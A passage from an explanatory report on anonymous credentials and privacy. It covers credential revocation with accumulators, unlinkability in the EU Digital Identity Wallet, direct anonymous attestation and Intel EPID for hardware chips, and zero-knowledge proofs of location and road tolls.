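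**Short-lived credentials.** The issuer makes every credential expire after, say, a day and cancels one by not renewing it, so verifiers don't have to look anything up. However, a thief can use a stolen credential until it expires, and an issuer with a million holders has to sign a million credentials a day. The issuer also sees each phone's IP address at renewal, but it learns little about where Anna uses her credential as long as the phone renews on a schedule and not just before she needs it. Many holders should share the same expiry time, because a time given to the second could identify one of them.

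**Accumulators.** An accumulator condenses the set of all valid credentials into a single number, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that theirs is in the set. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya adapted the idea to anonymous credentials in 2002, using the same kind of arithmetic as RSA. The steps below use the very small modulus 55 and the starting number 2:

1. The issuer gives each credential its own prime number and signs it as a hidden attribute. Anna gets 3, Ben gets 11 and Carla gets 13.
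2. The issuer multiplies the primes, which gives 429, and publishes the remainder when 2⁴²⁹ is divided by 55. This remainder, 17, is the accumulator.
3. Anna also gets a "witness", which includes everyone's prime except hers: 2¹⁴³ leaves 8. Raising it to the power of her own prime gives the accumulator, because 8³ = 512, which leaves 17.
4. To show her credential, Anna sends neither 8 nor 3. She proves in zero knowledge that she knows a witness and a prime that together produce 17, and that the issuer signed this prime in her credential.
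5. To revoke Ben's credential, the issuer leaves out his prime and publishes a new accumulator: 2³⁹ leaves 28. Ben's old witness still leads to 17, so his proofs now fail.
6. The issuer also publishes the cancelled prime, 11, so that the others can update their witnesses. Since 4 × 3 − 11 = 1, Anna computes 28⁴ ÷ 8 = 76,832, which leaves 52. Her new witness works, because 52³ = 140,608, which leaves 28.

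Ben cannot use the trick in step 6, because no two multiples of 11 differ by 1. He could calculate a new witness if he knew the factors of the modulus. The modulus in this example, 55, is easy to factor, but no ordinary computer can factor one of the size used in practice.

The verifier needs only the current accumulator, which is the same for everybody, but holders' phones have to process every cancellation. If Anna's phone fetched the updates only when she was about to show her credential, the server supplying them would learn when she was using it. If her phone used an old accumulator, the verifier could tell roughly when it was last online.

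| Method | What the issuer can learn | What the verifier can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about one credential | Which credential, when and by whom | An identifier for the credential | Privacy |
| Status list | Which verifiers fetch the list | The credential's position in the list | Large downloads; a delay until the next list |
| Short-lived credential | When the phone renews, and its IP address | The expiry time | Constant renewal; a delay until expiry |
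| Accumulator | When the phone fetches updates | How recent the phone's updates are | Regular updates by every holder; a more complex proof |

Short-lived credentials are probably good enough for proofs of age, which issuers rarely need to cancel quickly. A court may suspend a driving licence with immediate effect, so licences need a frequently updated list or an accumulator.

### Collusion and the European wallet

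None of these methods helps if the credential itself contains something that the issuer can recognise. The EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for identity documents and other credentials, has this problem. The EU regulation behind it says that the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking people. The framework must also support unlinkability wherever a service does not need to identify the user. (The regulation originally required "unlikeability", and the EU corrected it in April 2025, according to Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*.)

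The framework nevertheless uses two formats built on ordinary signatures: SD-JWT VC, a web format, and mdoc, the format of mobile driving licences. Both let the holder disclose some attributes and withhold others using the salted hashes described earlier, but the verifier always receives the issuer's signature, which is a fixed marker. Moro points out in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that the public key that ties a credential to a phone is another.

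In June 2024 a group of cryptographers criticised the framework and recommended BBS credentials. Schneier (2024) brought their feedback to a wider audience in *Security Analysis of the EU's Digital Wallet*. A month later, *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) addressed how to combine anonymous credentials with the secure hardware in phones. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, called the salted-hash approach "lame" and asked whether the proposed partial fix, batches of single-use credentials, would even be mandatory.

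As described earlier, batches do not stop an issuer and a verifier from comparing signatures, and the two don't need to plan it together. Suppose a government keeps a list of the signatures on Anna's proofs of age, and an adult website stores the signature and time of each visit. If the police seize the website's records, or a hacker publishes them, the government can find out that Anna visited the site and when.

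With BBS or a zero-knowledge proof about the existing signature, there would be nothing to look up. *Privacy and Security*, from Germany's interior ministry (BMI), lists as a requirement that an issuer and a verifier be unable to link a showing of a credential to when it was issued, unless the user discloses identifying information.

The obstacles are partly technical. The wallet's most secure credentials can use only cryptography from an approved EU list, which Flamini and colleagues note does not yet include zero-knowledge proofs. Moro adds that many organisations rely on fixed identifiers to investigate fraud and decide who is liable for it. They would have to pay for new systems that would mostly benefit users. Moro draws on technical documents, not interviews, but this is a plausible reason why a method that has existed for 25 years has still not been adopted.

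The wallet's designers have also concentrated on national identity cards, which people often use for tasks that require their name anyway, such as opening a bank account. Flamini and colleagues therefore suggest starting with online age checks, which need more privacy and less strict security. The EU's separate age-verification system already partly does this. According to Porcelli, its specification favours zero-knowledge proofs but also allows single-use copies from a dedicated provider. Users of these copies are still exposed to collusion.

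By mid-2026 the European standards body ETSI was working on a standard for zero-knowledge proofs in the wallet. Bormann and Lehmann describe two approaches under consideration for a second version. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that the wallet's technical framework has reached its third version and that the focus has shifted to testing and certification.

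Even the first version is late. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three that had by mid-September. On 2 December a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch was likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why the official did not count wallets that were already available, such as the Romanian one reported in Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

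### Addresses, timing and logs

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reaches a website from some IP address, which usually reveals the user's rough location and sometimes points to a household. Slamanig leaves this problem out of the definition of unlinkability and assumes that users have a separate tool for it, such as the Tor network, which passes traffic through several relays. Tor is slower than a direct connection, and Porcelli notes that websites challenge Tor users with puzzles more often than other visitors. A single relay is faster than Tor, but its operator can see who is connecting.

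Timing can link records that have nothing else in common. Suppose a million phones each renew a credential once a day, and Anna's phone does so four seconds before she visits a website. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, about 46 phones renew in any four seconds, so one visit doesn't identify her. But if she returns the next day under the same pseudonym, the issuer and the website can compare their records of both visits. The expected number of other phones that renewed just before both visits is 46 × 46 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.002, so the visitor is almost certainly Anna.

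The remedy is to renew at a random time, well before the credential is needed. But the phone then has to store credentials in advance, and they must stay valid longer, which gives a thief more time to use them.

A company that checks credentials for many websites could also compare visits across them by address and time. Some ordinary logins already allow similar tracking. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of websites with "sign in with" buttons use an intermediary, which can follow users from site to site. The paper's system gives the intermediary a different pseudonym for each website and encrypts the rest. A login took 2.08 seconds, compared with about 0.5 seconds normally. The protection assumes that the company that manages the accounts does not collude with the intermediary.

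The most complete record may be on the phone. Utah's law requires wallets to log each use, so that people can see who has asked for their data. Stanley warns that anyone who gets into the phone, such as an abusive partner or the police, could see every doctor, lawyer or church where the owner had shown the credential. The ACLU now recommends that entries be deleted by default after a few days or weeks. This seems sensible, although someone who discovers misuse months later would have less evidence for a complaint.

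### When the disclosed facts identify someone

A holder can also give themselves away by disclosing too much. Suppose that a million people in Europe have the same kind of credential, and that a verifier asks for a country, an age band and a professional licence. The shares below are invented:

| Facts disclosed so far | Share of the remaining holders who match | Holders left |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | – | 1,000,000 |
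| Country: Latvia | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| Age: 60–69 | 3 in 20 | 3,000 |
| Licence: ship's pilot | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |

The proof is still technically unlinkable, since any of the three pilots could have produced it. But anyone with a list of Latvian pilots can work out who the three are, and if only one of them was on duty that day, the verifier can identify the holder. The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated. If pilots tend to be older than other holders, somewhat more than three pilots would match.

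The simplest remedy is to ask for less information. A port checking only whether someone is a licensed pilot doesn't need their age, and leaving it out increases the group from 3 to 20. Leaving out the country as well would increase it to 1,000, but this requires an issuer-hiding credential, because the issuer's key would otherwise reveal the country. Flamini and colleagues build one from BBS. Their method converts the credential so that it is valid under a random key, then proves that this key is a disguised version of a trusted issuer's key. For 64 issuers, more than enough for the EU's 27 member states, the proof is under 5 KB. A version for thousands of issuers, such as universities, has a fixed proof size, but users and verifiers have to trust a third party to certify the issuers' keys. Neither version works with the single-use copies in the current wallet.

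Verifiers may also ask for more data than they need. From 24 December 2026, EU rules require verifiers to register before they can request data from a wallet, and Porcelli notes that the EU's reference wallet already checks their registration. Registration makes it easier to find out who is asking, but adds paperwork for every website that wants to check credentials directly. Utah's law makes verifiers state a purpose but, as Stanley points out, does not limit the purposes they may state.

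A verifier can also combine facts that a holder discloses at different times. If Anna proves her country on Monday and her licence on Tuesday, an unlinkable credential doesn't reveal that both proofs came from the same person, but the verifier can still link them if she is logged in to the same account both times.

### Places and times as identifiers

Each time someone shows a credential in person, they do so at a particular place and time, and a few of these points can be as distinctive as a rare licence. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records gave only the hour of each call or text and the antenna that handled it, with no names. The researchers checked whether a few random points from one person's record all appeared in anyone else's. Four points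 singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

Making the data less precise helped little. The share of people who could be singled out fell roughly with the tenth root of the precision, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth.

Critics object that a record can be unique without revealing whose it is. An attacker has to learn four of someone's places and times from another source and know that the person is in the data. If the records cover only one phone company's customers, the only matching record could belong to a customer who happened to be in the same places as the attacker's target. In 2016, David Sánchez and colleagues made a related criticism of a later study of credit-card records by de Montjoye's group, arguing that the study overstated the risk of re-identification and overlooked established ways to anonymise such data.

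These are good reasons not to read the 95% as the share of people an attacker could name. But people don't seem to be much harder to single out in larger populations. In 2021 Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

An unlinkable credential protects against this kind of analysis by keeping the points separate. A chain of gyms that checks only for a valid membership would record thousands of visits but could not tell which were by the same person. If the chain gave each member a fixed pseudonym, a few weeks of visits to different branches could form a distinctive pattern, and a colleague who knew the times and places of four of Anna's visits could probably find the rest. Changing the pseudonym every month would limit how much the colleague could find, but Anna might easily make four visits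 in a month. Changing it every day would protect her much better, but the gym could no longer use it to recognise a member it had banned.

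## Can hardware prove it is genuine without naming itself?

A chip can hold an anonymous credential, just as a person can. In direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a device proves that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (*Direct Anonymous Attestation*, 2004) designed DAA for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer. By 2016 millions of chips contained DAA, according to Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (*Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, 2016). But Intel has since abandoned its own version, and attestation on today's servers usually identifies the chip or the company that runs it.

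### The server that could track machines

Each TPM has its own endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. If the TPM signed every attestation with this key, all verifiers could recognise the machine. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two simpler ways to avoid this.

Manufacturers could put the same secret key in every TPM, so that all signatures looked alike. But if someone extracted that key from a single TPM and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real TPMs from fake ones.

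The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, first chose a certifying server called a Privacy CA. The TPM generates a new key and uses its endorsement key to prove to the server that it is genuine. The server then certifies the new key, which is the only key the verifier sees. If an endorsement key leaks, the server can stop accepting it.

The server has to be online whenever a TPM needs a new key, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. It also knows which TPM received each certificate. If the server shares its records with a verifier, or they leak to one, the verifier can identify the TPM. Single-use credentials issued to people in batches have the same weakness.

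### Joining, signing and verifying

DAA replaces the server's certificate with an anonymous credential for a secret number *f*, which never leaves the TPM. The TPM gets this credential by joining a group of genuine devices:

1. The TPM picks *f* and sends the issuer a commitment to it, along with a pseudonym computed from *f*. It proves in zero knowledge that both contain the same number.
2. The issuer encrypts a nonce so that only the holder of the endorsement key can read it. The TPM decrypts the nonce and returns a hash of the nonce and the commitment, which proves that the commitment came from a genuine TPM.
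3. The issuer compares the pseudonym with those of known stolen secrets. It can also limit how many credentials it gives to one TPM.
4. The issuer signs the hidden *f* with a Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature. It knows which TPM joined, but it does not know *f*.

The TPM shares the work of signing with its host, the computer around it:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and, if it wants to recognise returning devices, a base name such as its own name and the date.
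2. The host hashes the base name into a number ζ (zeta), called the base. The TPM computes the pseudonym *N* = ζᶠ mod *p*, where *p* is a large public prime.
3. The host disguises the credential with a fresh random number. It and the TPM then prove in zero knowledge that they hold a valid credential for some *f*, and that *N* contains the same *f*. The TPM can sign a new attestation key in this way and use that key for its later reports.

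The verifier checks the proof against the issuer's public key and confirms that ζ came from the right base name. It also has a list of secrets that attackers have extracted and published. It raises ζ to the power of each secret and rejects the device if any result equals *N*.

DAA is closely related to group signatures, which let any member of a group sign on the group's behalf. Group signature schemes usually let a manager find out who signed. Brickell and colleagues left this feature out of DAA, so not even the issuer can identify the TPM behind a signature.

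### Pseudonyms that last for a set period

The base determines which signatures a verifier can link. The pseudonym works like the one in a personhood credential, except that DAA's original version uses powers where the earlier formula used multiples. With the very small prime 23, two chips would have these pseudonyms:

| | March, base 2 | April, base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, *f* = 7 | 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 | 9⁷ leaves 4 |
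| Chip B, *f* = 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 9⁴ leaves 6 |

Every signature that chip A makes in March carries the number 13, so the verifier can count them. In April the verifier sees a 4 and a 6 and cannot tell which came from the chip that used 13 in March. A pseudonym that stays fixed for one device within a set period and cannot be linked across periods is called an epoch pseudonym. With numbers this small, anyone could find *f* by trying every possibility, but the prime in Camenisch's example settings has nearly 500 digits.

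The base has to come from a hash because a verifier that could choose it freely could link a chip's pseudonyms across periods. Suppose it chose 4, the square of March's base, as April's base. It could then square chip A's March pseudonym, 13, to get 8, because 13² = 169 leaves 8. Chip A's April pseudonym would also be 8, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves 8. When the bases come from a hash, nobody knows such a relation between them.

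DAA doesn't set the length of a period. The TPM can use a random base each time, which makes all its signatures unlinkable. A verifier can require a new base every day, or keep the same base forever, which gives each device a permanent pseudonym. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses base names as an anonymous rate limit, much like the tags described earlier.

Camenisch also describes a way to count devices without recording what they do. The device first attests with a long-lasting base, and the verifier checks that its pseudonym has not appeared too often. The device then receives a single-use anonymous credential and uses it to access the service, this time with a random base. A verifier can link the checks to each other but not to the services. The device would have to wait between the two steps because their timing could otherwise connect them.

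Whatever base is used, DAA hides a device only among devices with the same issuer. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) confirms that an eavesdropper can learn the issuer from a signature. If every cloud company ran its own issuer, each signature would reveal the company.

### How EPID excludes a device nobody can identify

DAA's list of published secrets is useless against a thief who extracts a secret and keeps it private. Intel's version of DAA, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), addresses this problem. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys.

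Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, give the example of a thief who uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a decryption key for films. The thief builds the decryption key into a copying program but never publishes the EPID key. Investigators who find the program can trace the decryption key to the EPID signature used to obtain it. They still don't know which device the thief broke into, but they can put the signature on a revocation list.

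Suppose such a list contains chip A's March signature from the previous example, with base 2 and pseudonym 13. To attest, every device must now prove in zero knowledge that raising 2 to the power of its own secret does not give 13. Chip B can prove this because its result is 16, but chip A and any device using a copy of its key cannot.

EPID therefore has two ways to revoke a single device:

- **By exposed key.** The verifier tests each signature against the published keys, and the device does no extra work. But anyone can run the same test on old signatures, so all of the device's past activity becomes linkable. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty. It is a harsh one when the owner did nothing wrong and somebody else stole the key.
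- **By signature.** The device needs one extra proof for each entry on the list. Intel's documentation notes that every entry slows down signing for the whole group. If a proof took 5 milliseconds, a list of ten signatures would add 50 milliseconds and a list of 1,000 would add 5 seconds.

The issuer keeps the list short by leaving out any signature made with a key it has already revoked. It can also revoke a whole group at once, but this excludes the group's honest devices too.

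Brickell and Li considered a simpler design in which a manager could identify the device behind any signature. They rejected it because the manager could then trace people at any time without their knowledge. With EPID, a manager could still trace an honest owner by putting one of the owner's signatures on the revocation list and waiting to see which device failed the check. But the owner can discover this by looking at the list, which makes it considerably better than secret tracing.

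Signature revocation is practical only if key thefts are rare. Brickell and Li expected them to be, because they thought that extracting a key from secure hardware would require a physical attack. But in 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues' Foreshadow attack used software alone to extract EPID keys from processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's first widely available TEE.

### Why Intel returned to identifying certificates

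With EPID, a company checking an SGX machine sent the evidence to a server run by Intel. In *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel reported that large companies wanted to run their own attestation services. Intel released a set of tools for this, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which use ordinary ECDSA signatures. Starting with the Ice Lake generation, Intel's main line of server processors supported only DCAP. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025.

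Intel's *Orientation Guide* lists the reasons for the change:

- Some data centres cannot reach outside servers while they are running.
- Some companies do not want another company to make their decisions about trust.
- Applications spread over many computers work better without a single point of verification.
- Some operators have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy.

Intel does not spell out the last reason, but an operator might well want to know which of its machines produced an attestation. Intel later said that customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel, which covers the other reasons. Customers seem to have objected more to the central service than to the anonymity.

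Under DCAP, each processor derives a signing key from its own root key, of which Intel keeps a copy. Intel certifies this signing key, as Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains. The data centre downloads the certificates when it installs its machines and stores them for later checks.

DCAP lets every verifier recognise a processor each time it attests, and two verifiers can compare their records, but Intel no longer has to receive a request whenever somebody checks a machine. This was probably a good trade for cloud companies, whose customers already know whose servers they are renting. It would be a bad one for home computers, because services could use the certificate to track a person from one service to another. It also makes it harder for a chip owner to keep the size of its fleet secret, since anyone who collects enough attestations can count its processors.

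### One chip, one company or 100,000 devices

AMD lets cloud companies choose between two keys. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), one of them, the VCEK, is unique to a chip and its firmware version, and its certificate contains the chip's hardware ID. Anyone who needs the certificate can request it from AMD's server by that ID, so AMD could record which chip somebody was checking. Operators can avoid this by downloading certificates in advance.

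The other key, the VLEK, belongs to a cloud company. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the key's certificate contains an identifier for the company but none for the chip. All of the company's machines with the same product and firmware version can use the same key, so a tenant can learn from it who operates the machine but not which machine it is. But the attestation report has a separate field for the chip's ID, which would still identify the machine if left filled in. A Linux patch that Rapan (2023) reviewed includes a setting that fills this field with zeros.

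As in the H100 procedure described earlier, Nvidia gives every GPU its own certificate.

One standard from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys and hardware security keys, requires much larger groups, with at least 100,000 devices sharing an attestation key. A website can then check that a login device is a genuine product of a certain model but cannot recognise the device from the attestation. FIDO also developed a version of DAA, but the web standard for these devices dropped it in 2021.

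| Attestation key | What a signature reveals | If a thief copies the key from one device |
|---|---|---|
| Intel DCAP, AMD VCEK, Nvidia | The individual chip | The manufacturer can revoke that chip |
| AMD VLEK | The cloud company | The thief can imitate any of the company's machines that use the key; revoking it affects them all |
| FIDO shared key | The model or batch | Websites must reject at least 100,000 devices or accept the risk |
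| DAA or EPID | The issuer's group | The issuer can revoke one device, but only after finding its secret or, with EPID, one of its signatures |

DAA and EPID are the only entries that combine a large anonymity set with a way to exclude a single device. A shared key is much simpler, though, and suits cheap products for which a rare theft would do limited harm. It suits AI chips less well, because a government that badly wanted to copy the key might well succeed.

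### Known flaws and costs

DAA cannot hide a device from its own host. All of the TPM's messages pass through the host, so malware there can add an identifier to each one. Camenisch notes that removing the malware restores anonymity. This is a minor problem for a data-centre chip, because the owner normally controls the host and has no reason to expose its own chips.

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that dishonest administrators could violate users' privacy by exploiting the work that DAA leaves to the host. One risk is that the TPM sends a pseudonym when it joins. If the issuer and a verifier used the same base, this pseudonym would match the one used for signing, which could identify the signer because the issuer knows which TPM joined. Their *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* found that even a passive eavesdropper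 could exploit a flaw in the original protocol. They corrected the protocol and proved the new version secure in a model that assumes perfect cryptography.

The security proofs also had problems. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, found that insecure protocols could satisfy the existing definitions of security. Camenisch and colleagues later found errors in the proofs of several newer schemes and presented a replacement with a full proof. An error in a proof does not mean that anyone can break the scheme, but engineers had standardised DAA and built it into hardware before cryptographers agreed on what it had to guarantee. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes the version in the old TPM 1.2 as no longer secure; TPM 2.0 has a newer one.

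DAA is also slow on a small chip. In Camenisch's description of the original scheme, the TPM computes six powers of large numbers for each signature, one of them with an exponent of nearly 2,800 bits. The host does much of the remaining work. With his example settings, the signature is about 1.2 KB, compared with 64 bytes for a common ECDSA signature. Elliptic-curve versions such as Brickell and Li's have much smaller signatures.

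To keep the original scheme secure, the issuer should run the joining protocol with only about 20 to 30 devices at once. At 25 per batch, 10,000 chips would need 400 batches, which is manageable because a device seldom needs to join again.

*Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015) observes that most projects preferred a Privacy CA because DAA was complex. A quantum computer could link DAA's pseudonyms, just as it could link the rate-limit tags described earlier. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes work on lattice-based versions of DAA.

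### Anonymity makes theft harder to detect

As with credentials on phones, a verifier may not notice copies of an anonymous chip's key. How much it can notice depends on the base. Suppose that a thief makes 1,000 copies of one DAA secret and that each copy attests once a day to the same verifier:

| Base | What the verifier sees | What it can link for an honest device |
|---|---|---|
| Random each time | Apparently 1,000 devices | Nothing |
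| New every day | One pseudonym that appears 1,000 times a day | One day's attestations |
| Never changes | One pseudonym that appears 1,000 times a day | Every attestation to that verifier |

If the base changes daily, the verifier can block the suspicious pseudonym, but the copies return under a new one the next day. To exclude them for longer, the verifier needs *f* itself or a signature list like EPID's. The thief could also spread the copies over 1,000 verifiers with different bases, so that each verifier would see what looks like one normal device.

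In Foreshadow, Van Bulck and colleagues pointed out that a single compromised Intel SGX processor was enough to undermine trust in all of them, because a verifier could not tell from an attestation's signature which processor had signed it. An attacker with one extracted EPID key could therefore imitate a genuine SGX processor anywhere.

Excluding one known device is also difficult. Suppose an issuer learns from a warehouse inspection that a thief has taken a particular chip, but the issuer has neither the chip's secret nor any signature it can link to the chip. The issuer can refuse to renew the chip's credential, but the current one works until it expires. With 90-day credentials, the thief could keep using it for up to three months.

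Brickell and Li see no need to revoke a stolen device, because it is still genuine. That is reasonable if the verifier only wants to know whether the hardware is genuine. But an export authority also cares who has the chip, and a smuggled chip may be genuine.

The pseudonym a chip gives when it joins could in principle solve this problem. It has the same form as an entry on an EPID signature list, so an issuer that had recorded every chip's pseudonym could add the missing chip's pseudonym to the list. Each chip would then have to prove that its secret was not the one behind that entry, which the missing chip could not do. The issuer still could not trace the chip's earlier signatures, but it could exclude any chip it chose, so owners would need a way to inspect the list and challenge entries.

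## Can someone prove a fact about their location and keep the rest secret?

An export rule may depend only on which country a chip is in, and a streaming service may need to know only which country a viewer is in. Whoever checks the location usually receives more detail, such as a network address or exact coordinates. A region proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a position lies inside a stated area, made without revealing the position itself. Computers can now make one in under a second, but the proof is reliable only if the position used to make it is.

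### Proving that a hidden point is inside a region

The proof has to start from a position the holder can no longer change, because either someone the verifier trusts has signed it or the holder has already committed to it.

Suppose that a map uses steps of 1 km and that a region runs from 30 to 42 on the west–east axis. Anna's committed position is 37. She has to show that 37 − 30 and 42 − 37 are both at least zero, without revealing the 37:

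1. She writes the two differences, 7 and 5, as four binary digits each: 0111 and 0101.
2. She commits to each digit separately and proves that it is either 0 or 1.
3. She proves that the digits add up to the distances between her committed position and the two edges.

Someone at position 44 could not do this, because 42 − 44 = −2. The proof works with remainders modulo a huge prime, where −2 becomes the prime minus 2, which is too large to write in four binary digits. Anna repeats the proof for the south–north axis, and the verifier learns only that she is in the rectangle.

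Real positions are latitudes and longitudes on a globe, so the calculation is harder. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public grid that divides the Earth into cells, almost all of them hexagons. The cells come in 16 sizes, from over 4 million km² down to less than 1 m². The holder proves that the hidden coordinates fall inside a certain cell, and the cell's size determines how precisely the verifier learns the location.

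Finding the right cell requires sines, cosines and many fractions. Ordinary computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of every operation. Most proof systems handle only whole numbers. If the proof left any freedom in the rounding, a cheat just outside a cell could choose roundings that place them inside it. Ernstberger and colleagues therefore built proofs that follow the standard rounding rules exactly.

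They tested the method with an application that tells Alice whether Bob is nearby. Bob took 0.26 seconds to prove that he was or wasn't close, and Alice could check about 470 proofs a second. The Technical University of Munich (2025), where some of the team work, suggests using the same floating-point method to verify physical measurements and machine-learning systems.

Hexagons don't follow borders, and a large one on the coast of Singapore would also contain part of Malaysia. *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies irregular zones. It lays a square grid over the map and stores information about each cell in a public table, so the proof only has to look up a cell. The simplest table records whether the centre of each cell is inside the zone. A better one records how far each corner of the cell is from the zone's edge, with a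 minus sign for corners inside the zone.

For example, suppose the two left corners of a cell are 40 m inside a zone (−40 m) and the two right corners are 20 m outside it (+20 m). The proof uses a weighted average of these values, which is −10 m for a point halfway across, inside the zone, and +5 m for a point three-quarters of the way across, outside it. A table with one answer per cell would give the same answer for both points.

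Lee and colleagues tested their tables on 1,052 overlapping zones in a 2 km square of Beijing. With cells of about 125 m, the distance table was right about every zone for about 61% of points, compared with about 1% for a table that recorded whether most of each cell was inside the zone. Checking a proof took about 1.4 times as long with the distance table. An accuracy of 61% would be too low for enforcing a law, but a national border is a much easier case because most points are far from it. A regulator could also count every cell that touches the border as outside, so that errors would only count against the holder.

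### The proof inherits any error in the position

A region proof, like any zero-knowledge proof about a committed value, cannot show that the value is true. If a phone's satellite receiver reports Oslo while the phone is in Cairo, its owner can still produce a valid proof of being in Norway.

A true position can also mislead if it is old or comes from another device. A holder could sign a position in Norway on Monday, fly to Egypt, and prove on Tuesday that the signed position was in Norway. The proof must also show that the signature is recent, that it belongs to the device now answering, and that the answer responds to the verifier's nonce. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) classifies cases in which a proof of nearness is not tied to its context in this way.

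### Where a trustworthy position can come from

**Nearby witnesses.** In 2009 Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman proposed that Wi-Fi access points hand out signed location proofs. The access point signs a statement containing its own position, the time and the device's public key. Because Wi-Fi has a short range, the device must be close, unless somebody nearby relays its messages. Whoever runs the access point, or later sees the signed statement, can tell which key was there and when.

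Later designs were meant to limit this. VeriPlace, from 2010, divides the information among separate organisations so that none of them knows both the user and the place. In APPLAUS, from 2011, phones confirm one another's positions over Bluetooth under changing pseudonyms. The holder could also keep the signed statement secret and show only a region proof about it, so that only the holder and the witness would know the exact place. But witnesses can lie, and friends in different cities could vouch for one another.

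**Distance bounding.** Stefan Brands and David Chaum described this method in 1993. It rests on the same principle as timing a chip's reply to a landmark server, but uses a direct radio link:

1. The device commits to a string of secret random bits.
2. The verifier sends a single random bit. The device combines it with its next secret bit and replies immediately.
3. They repeat this, say, 32 times, and the verifier times each reply.
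4. The device opens its commitment and signs the whole exchange.

Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip time allows at most 15 cm of distance. A device that is too far away can reply in time only by guessing the challenge before it arrives. Its chance of guessing all 32 bits is (1/2)³², or about 1 in 4 billion. The electronics have to be fast, because each microsecond of unexplained delay adds 150 m to the distance bound.

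The verifier learns that the device is within a few metres of the verifier's antenna. If the device signs with an anonymous credential, the verifier learns only that some genuine device is there. However, the owner of a distant device can give its secret key to an accomplice beside the antenna, which is the same problem as with copied chip keys.

**Authenticated satellite signals.** Europe's Galileo satellites send an authentication code with their navigation messages and publish the key used to make each code about half a minute later. A forger would need the key before it is public. This method is the most private of the three because the satellites only broadcast, so only the receiver learns its location.

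It is less effective against a dishonest owner. The code shows that the message came from a satellite but not when the signal arrived, and a receiver calculates its position from arrival times. An attacker can record genuine signals and replay them with small delays. An owner could also put an antenna in a permitted country and send its signal to a receiver elsewhere.

| Source of the position | Who learns the location | How a dishonest holder could cheat |
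|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi access point or other witness | The witness, and anyone who sees its statement | Find a witness who will lie, or relay messages |
| Distance bounding | The verifier whose antenna is nearby | Give the secret key to someone near the antenna |
| Authenticated satellite signal | Only the receiver | Replay or redirect the signals, or tamper with the receiver |

### Adding up tolls that nobody can read

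A region proof covers one place at one time. Road tolls may depend on every road a driver used in a month, so an authority needs to know that the total is right and that nothing is missing. An ordinary toll transponder sends an account number at every gate, which lets the operator reconstruct the driver's route. *VPriv* (Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, 2009) and *PrETP* (Balasch, Rial and colleagues, 2010) describe systems that charge the right amount without a record of the driver's route. Popa and colleagues noted in a presentation of their work that lawyers had already used route data from the American E-ZPass system in civil cases.

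Both systems use commitments that a server can add up without opening them. In a version with very small numbers, the commitment to a price *p* with a random number *r* is the remainder when 2ᵖ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. Anna makes two journeys that cost €2 and €3, and picks the random numbers 4 and 5:

- The commitment to €2 is 2² × 3⁴ = 324, which leaves 2.
- The commitment to €3 is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, which leaves 12.
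- The server multiplies the commitments: 2 × 12 = 24, which leaves 1.
- Anna reveals only the two sums, €5 and 9. The server calculates 2⁵ × 3⁹ = 629,856, which also leaves 1, so the total is right.

### VPriv: unnamed points on a server

VPriv leaves the location data with the server but removes the names:

1. **Registration.** Anna's software picks about 2,000 random tags for the month. It gives the server commitments to them, under her name, but not the tags themselves.
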